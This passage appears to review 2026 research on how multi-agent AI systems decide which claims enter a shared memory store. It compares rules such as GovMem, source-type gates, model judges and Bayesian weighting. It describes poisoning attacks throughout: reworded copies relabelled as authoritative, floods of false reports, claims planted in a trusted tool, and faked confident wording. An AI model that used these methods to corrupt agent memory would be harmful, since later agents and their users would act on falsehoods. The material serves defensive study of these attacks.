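|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count occurrences | 120 | 53 | 44.2% | 67 | 0 |
| Count distinct sources | 110 | 44 | 40.0% | 66 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 | 9.7% | 65 | 45 |
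| Send all correlated claims to review | 61 | 2 | 3.3% | 59 | 59 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 3.2% | 30 | 83 |

GovMem promoted only one unsafe claim, but it sent 69% of the candidates to human review and promoted fewer than half of the safe ones on its own. A simpler rule, which sent every claim with correlated evidence to review, was about as safe, promoted nearly twice as many safe claims, and needed less review. GovMem's low error rate is also uncertain. On 35 candidates held back for testing, its false promotion rate was 11.1%, with an uncertainty interval from 0 to 37.5%.

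The annotators could call a claim safe only if its evidence was independent or someone had explicitly verified it. A true claim supported only by copies therefore counted as unsafe, which favours rules that look for copying. In a subset of 83 candidates, 7 of the 46 with independent evidence were unsafe, compared with 31 of the 37 whose evidence was correlated, untrusted or of unknown origin, a gap that follows partly from the definition of "safe".

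GovMem did much worse on records from SWE-agent and OpenHands, two programs whose agents fix software. Qi and colleagues selected 133 candidates for close human review: 72 that GovMem's grouping rule had promoted, 11 that had passed a verification check, and 50 borderline cases. The reviewers rejected 114, kept 19 for further review, and found none safe to promote automatically. All 11 verified claims failed the review, and the evidence for them was mostly standard test output, warnings, file listings and the agents' own commentary.

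The two reviewers initially gave the same label to only 78 of the 133 candidates, but they never agreed that a candidate was safe. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so the result doesn't mean that such records contain nothing worth promoting.

### Six agents sharing a store

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, removed the human reviewer and traced how each claim affected later answers. Their Correlated Promotion Benchmark runs teams of six agents for six rounds on invented facts. In one scenario, one agent reads that the Croften county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another reads that it appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent receives a register document confirming Kyle's appointment.

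Each agent proposes claims for the shared store and lists its sources. The rule under test then either promotes each claim to the store or leaves it out. From the next round on, all the agents can read and repeat the promoted claims. At the end, a separate agent, the consumer, answers a question using only the store. Because the researchers wrote all the documents, they know which claims are true and which documents are copies.

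They ran 100 set-ups with each of Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. The table shows the lowest and highest results across the four models. The first two columns are shares of the false and true claims that the agents proposed. The last column covers only scenarios with a true answer.

| Rule | False claims promoted | True claims promoted | Answers asserting a falsehood | Correct answers |
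|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model as judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Rules that discount copies | 12–33% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 13–17% |
| Source-type gate | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

In this benchmark, the majority vote promotes a claim if at least one cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it. Its results depended on how the agents cited their sources. Llama's agents usually repeated false claims without citing anything, so the vote rejected 89% of them, but it rejected none with Qwen.

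The fourth row covers three rules. The first requires two sources after merging near-identical text. The second, Dong and colleagues' DEPEN, infers copying from patterns of agreement. The third, from Qi and colleagues, sends correlated claims to review. All three refused a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones, probably because few true claims had two sources with clearly different wording. The consumer therefore often had no claims in memory to answer from.

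Sending correlated claims to review worked well in Qi and colleagues' trial. In this trial, nobody was available to review them, so claims sent to review stayed out of the store. Much of the rule's earlier success may therefore have depended on having people available to approve good claims.

The source-type gate promotes a claim only if it has recent support from an authoritative kind of source, such as a register, and nothing contradicts it. The gate kept false answers rare without leaving the store nearly empty. With it, 90% of answers were correct in two kinds of scenario where an authoritative source was available, but none were correct in the kind that combined a background fact with later information. OpenClaw's origin labels are similar in principle, but they record who could have planted a claim, not which kind of source is likely to have accurate information.

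A combination of signals may do better than any of these rules alone. In a separate test with fixed evidence, the best hand-written rule chose the intended action in 36.8% of cases. Two simple classifiers trained on the same kind of evidence did so in about 65%. The classifiers needed the complete evidence for each case, so the researchers could not use them in the live teams.

### Rewording a copy or changing its label

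Li and colleagues also gave one agent a false document and a copy of it in the same round. The copy was identical, reworded, or reworded and labeled as a register document. The table shows how often the consumer then asserted the falsehood.

| Rule | Identical copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labeled as a register document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Two independent sources | 0% | 68% | 75% |
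| DEPEN | 0% | 65% | 72% |
| Source-type gate | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Two sources, merging text by meaning | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Two sources, with perfect lineage | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rules that detected copies by their similar wording failed when the copies were reworded. Rewording didn't affect the source-type gate, but the gate failed when a copy had an authoritative label. Merging text by meaning caught most copies but risked also merging separate reports of the same fact.

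The last rule used the researchers' own record of which documents were copies, which no working system would have. It refused every claim whose second source was a copy, including the true ones. When two sources independently supported a claim, the rule promoted true claims in 90% of set-ups but also promoted false ones in 95%, because even a perfect record of copying can't show whether independent sources are right.

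The test doesn't show how often separate sources would make the same mistake in practice, because the researchers wrote the pairs of false reports themselves. If two agents are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, both will report a deletion 64% of the time when it happened and 4% of the time when it didn't. A rule requiring two independent sources would then filter out many errors.

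### Once a falsehood is in the store

When the store held one false claim and no true claim about the question, the consumer asserted the false claim in 97% to 99% of tests, depending on the model. This is partly because the instructions described the store as containing "vetted beliefs" and told the consumer to use nothing else. In Kwon's experiments, by contrast, agents avoided acting on a false note when they also had a correct staff directory.

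A true claim in the store also helped. With one false and one true claim, the consumer gave only the false answer in 24 of 160 tests and gave both answers in another 46. With three or more false claims beside a true one, it gave only the false answer in 42% of 24 tests. Repetition could explain the difference, but the sample is small, and the consumer never gave only the false answer in the eight tests with exactly two false claims. All these cases came from scenarios in which an authoritative document later confirmed the true claim.

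None of the rules removed a claim from the store. The benchmark allowed a rule to contest, demote or replace earlier claims, but all 1,695 promoted falsehoods remained uncorrected.

Li and colleagues also tested the loop in which agents read stored claims and write them back. They had the system promote every claim, then ran the same 60 set-ups with agents that couldn't read the store. With Claude Opus 5, the number of proposed claims fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per set-up, so about three-quarters of the proposals depended on reading the store. The number of false claims written only fell from 28 to 27, and with Qwen it was 33 both times.

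The loop therefore added a lot of agreement but almost no falsehoods. But a system that promotes everything accepts a false claim the first time it appears, so repeating the claim can't make it more likely to be admitted. Repetition could matter much more under a recurrence threshold, but the researchers did not test the loop with any rule that counts support.

### Recording roots, types and dates

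He and Yu would give a system the lineage that most of these rules lacked. Their design stores claims in a graph with arrows from each item to whatever the system derived from it. For the backup claim, a small graph might look like this:

```
handover file ---+---> note A
                 |
                 +---> note B ---+
                                 +---> summary C
folder listing ------> note D ---+
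```

The handover file is the only root of notes A and B, and the folder listing is the only root of note D. Summary C has both roots. Notes A and D are independent because they share no root, while A and B aren't. Summary C shares a root with every note, so it isn't independent of any of them. The four items therefore contain at most two independent pieces of evidence.

The graph also helps with corrections. If someone discovers that the handover file is wrong, the system can revoke it, and notes A and B lose their support. Note D keeps its support, but summary C does so only if the system has recorded that the folder listing is enough to justify it.

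He and Yu call the approach typed provenance because each item also has a type, such as an observation, a person's report, an interpretation or a hypothesis. A system can't derive an observation from a hypothesis or an unverified web page, so a guess can't become an observation when a model summarises it. Each claim also has a start and end date for its validity. If a claim about the backups expires in April, the agent can't present it as current in May without qualification.

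The researchers compared the design with two simpler rules on 24 hand-written cases. The design released none of the 19 unsafe statements without qualification and allowed all five valid ones, while a rule that checked only source labels released 18 of the unsafe statements. These results show that the program follows its specification on those cases. The tests involved no language model, so they don't show whether it could build such a graph from ordinary conversations.

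Building the graph may be the hardest part. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, agents were supposed to list any stored claims they had relied on, but the Qwen agents listed none for any of the 78 claims they proposed in the main scenarios. Software can log what an agent reads but not which parts it uses. If the system treats everything an agent has read as a source, the graph will trace a genuine inspection of the server to the same root as the old notes. Having the agent inspect the server before reading the notes would avoid this.

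### Weighting claims by source and wording

Instead of accepting or refusing each report, a memory system can give it a weight. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes a system that keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it with Bayes' theorem. Each report has a reliability, r, between 0 and 1:

r = min(trust in the channel, confidence of the wording)

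Confident wording can't raise a report's reliability, r, above the limit set by its channel. If a fact has two possible values, a report multiplies the odds of the value it states by r/(1 − r). A reliability of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 4, 0.5 leaves them unchanged, and 0.2 divides them by 4. Each repetition of a claim by an untrusted channel (r below 0.5) therefore lowers the probability the system assigns to it.

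This explains the system's resistance to floods of false reports. In a simulation, four trusted reports established a fact, and an attacker then made false reports through a channel with a trust level of 0.2. Even 50 false reports never changed the system's belief, while ten were enough to win a majority vote every time. Singh found that the protection held at trust levels up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. With more possible values, the formula would make repetition effective at lower trust levels, such as those above 0.25 when there are four values.

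The same limit also blocks true corrections. When Singh sent correct information through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. An attacker could also get around the limit by planting a claim in a tool that the system trusted, which returned the attack's success rate to 100%. To prevent this, the system has to keep the original trust level attached to the claim through every tool. Singh simulated such tracking but did not build it for a working system.

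To test the value of wording, Singh wrote 60 scenarios in which people stated changing or disputed facts with different degrees of confidence. In four of the five kinds of scenario, confident statements tended to be correct. The average accuracy on those four was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weight statements by their wording | 100% |
| Have a model read all the original statements | 90% |
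| Accept the latest statement | 67% |
| Accept the most frequent value | 46% |

Frequency did worst partly because an outdated value can remain the most common one after a fact changes, and it scored 0% on recent changes. Preserving a speaker's "maybe" or "I think" clearly helped here, but only because Singh had made confidence a good guide to truth. In the fifth kind of scenario, where people stated falsehoods confidently and truths hesitantly, weighting by wording scored 0% and frequency scored 50%.

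An attacker can also imitate confidence. The system gave a wording score of 0.96 to a planted claim that was described as confirmed and verified. Hedges are therefore useful evidence when speakers are honest, but they don't protect the system against someone trying to deceive it.

Raw records keep hedges and details that a summary would lose. On 30 facts about a software project, 3% became unanswerable when a model had to convert the text into structured beliefs. But a model that rereads all the original statements for every question has to process more text as the memory grows. In ordinary conversations, updating probabilities may bring no benefit over keeping the latest value. The two methods were about equally accurate on 385 questions from the LoCoMo benchmark, because those conversations rarely contain unreliable, conflicting reports.

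### Asking models to judge

In Qi and colleagues' trial, GPT-5.5 promoted nearly all the safe claims and only seven unsafe ones. In Li and colleagues' main scenarios, two of the smaller judges promoted almost every claim. Qwen promoted all 78 of its team's claims, and Gemma promoted 253 of 258. The other two judges were stricter with true and false claims alike. Across all 100 set-ups, Llama refused about two-thirds of both, while Claude Opus 5 refused about half of the false claims and more than half of the true ones. On the fixed test, Claude promoted 7.7% of the claims it should have withheld, compared with 23% to 29% for the three smaller models. But it kept out so many claims that it chose the intended action no more often than they did.

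Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, instead asked one model five times how strongly a source supported a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, and promoted the claim if the average was at least 0.7. Half of the candidate claims in the tests were false, usually because the researchers had changed one detail. The false promotion rate is again the share of promoted claims that were false.

| Test material | False promotion | True claims promoted |
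|---|---|---|
| Short artificial texts | 1.2% | 100% |
| Long conversations from LoCoMo | 34.1% | 58% |
| Conversations about people's lives | 36.7% | 93% |

The gate had a near-perfect result on artificial texts, but on real conversations it still promoted about 22 of the 41 false claims (last row). Zhang and Li also offer a version that uses a single yes-or-no question and runs at least ten times as fast, but it is less suited to long conversations.

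This kind of gate compares a claim with a text or with existing memory, not with the world. A note that accurately copies a mistaken handover file would pass. In the conversation tests, the researchers had already stored the correct facts. If they had stored the false versions first, the gate would presumably have favoured those. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in a related check from the A-MemGuard system. The check refused at most 1% of false claims with three of the models and 18% with the fourth, because the false claims usually came with a source that supported them.

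Repeating the question reduces random variation in a model's answers, but it can't correct a misreading that the model makes every time. Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, which resembles judging whether a source supports a claim. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of judges was

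9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the majority would have been right on about 94% if the models' errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected with independent errors. Unanimous answers were right only 91% of the time, and better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

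Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of 100 people chose. People disagreed about many of the items, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable interpretations. The study did not test memory systems. Still, a system that collects nine judgments on each claim may get little more than two judgments' worth of evidence.

### Testing claims and letting them expire

An agent can test some claims by taking an action that would turn out differently if the claim were false. If an agent restores Friday's backup on Saturday, the claim that the server deletes it is wrong. A successful run of unrelated software tests doesn't show whether the server keeps the backup, even if "passed" appears throughout the log. GovMem's 11 rejected verifications show how easily a system can confuse an unrelated success with a test of the claim.

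*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a system that uses outcomes to judge sources rather than to judge individual claims. Agents from different organisations rate tools, websites and other agents after using them. Cairn adds up the good and bad ratings and halves each rating's weight every three days. It keeps a score close to 0.5 until there is enough evidence, so one terrible rating lowers a new tool's score only to 0.458.

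In simulations, Cairn's scores for unreliable agents closely matched how often those agents were right. But Cairn depends on most raters being honest. When agents that gave every other agent the lowest rating became about as numerous as honest ones, the system began to classify nearly all honest agents as bad. Detection of bad sources almost completely failed when agents refused to use anything with a low score, because they stopped producing the evidence needed to identify those sources. A memory system that never rechecks refused claims could have a similar problem.

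Cairn's three-day half-life also shows how hard it is to choose an expiry rule. If an agent checks the server every Friday, each check keeps only 20% of its original weight a week later. The evidence never adds up to more than about 1.25 checks, however many years this continues. Cairn's formula converts that total to a confidence of 0.29, just under the default minimum of 0.3 for recommending a source. Such rapid forgetting may suit a website that changes daily, but it would discard good evidence about a stable weekly job.

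In He and Yu's system, each fact can have its own explicit dates, but someone has to know how long the fact is likely to remain true. The system correctly handled all three cases with expired or not-yet-valid claims. Singh's system lets beliefs drift back toward uncertainty when no new evidence arrives, but the LoCoMo tests never triggered this feature. Neither study shows how many true claims an expiry rule would lose in practice.

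### Two rules from human judgment

Community Notes lets users of the social media platform X add context to posts. As *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains, a note appears publicly only if, roughly speaking, people on both sides of the political spectrum rate it as helpful. The algorithm uses the ratings to estimate where each note falls along the main line of disagreement, so even a thousand ratings from one side can't replace support from the other.

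Under this rule, a claim would enter agents' memory only with support from agents that usually disagree. Five agents that copy the same notes would normally agree, so their support would come from one side. But agents that look after servers may not have stable disagreements, and an attacker could prepare false identities on both sides. No published trial seems to have tested this rule on agent memory.

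Another rule chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer. Prelec and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for cases where most people share a misconception. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more common than predicted. Suppose three of five agents read in a handover file that the server deletes its backups, and they repeat the claim. The other two know what the file says, but they have checked and know that the server doesn't delete them. Suppose also that the agents predict, on average, that 80% will say it does and 20% will say it doesn't. The actual split is 60% to 40%, so "it doesn't" is more common than predicted and the rule chooses it.

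In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this rule for language models, estimating the predictions from how the models' answers vary together. In their analysis, the rule's expected advantage for the correct answer was no larger than majority voting's. They suggest that capable models have less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits in human crowds. Their main proof assumes that models' errors are independent once the correct answer is known. Kohli's results contradict this assumption, but the paper also extends the theory to cases without it.

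These methods were tested on question sets and health data, and nobody seems to have tried the surprisingly popular rule on agent memory either. A store full of copied notes may suit the rule better than an ordinary set of questions, because agents that have checked a fact for themselves can also read the popular false note and so could predict that others will repeat it.
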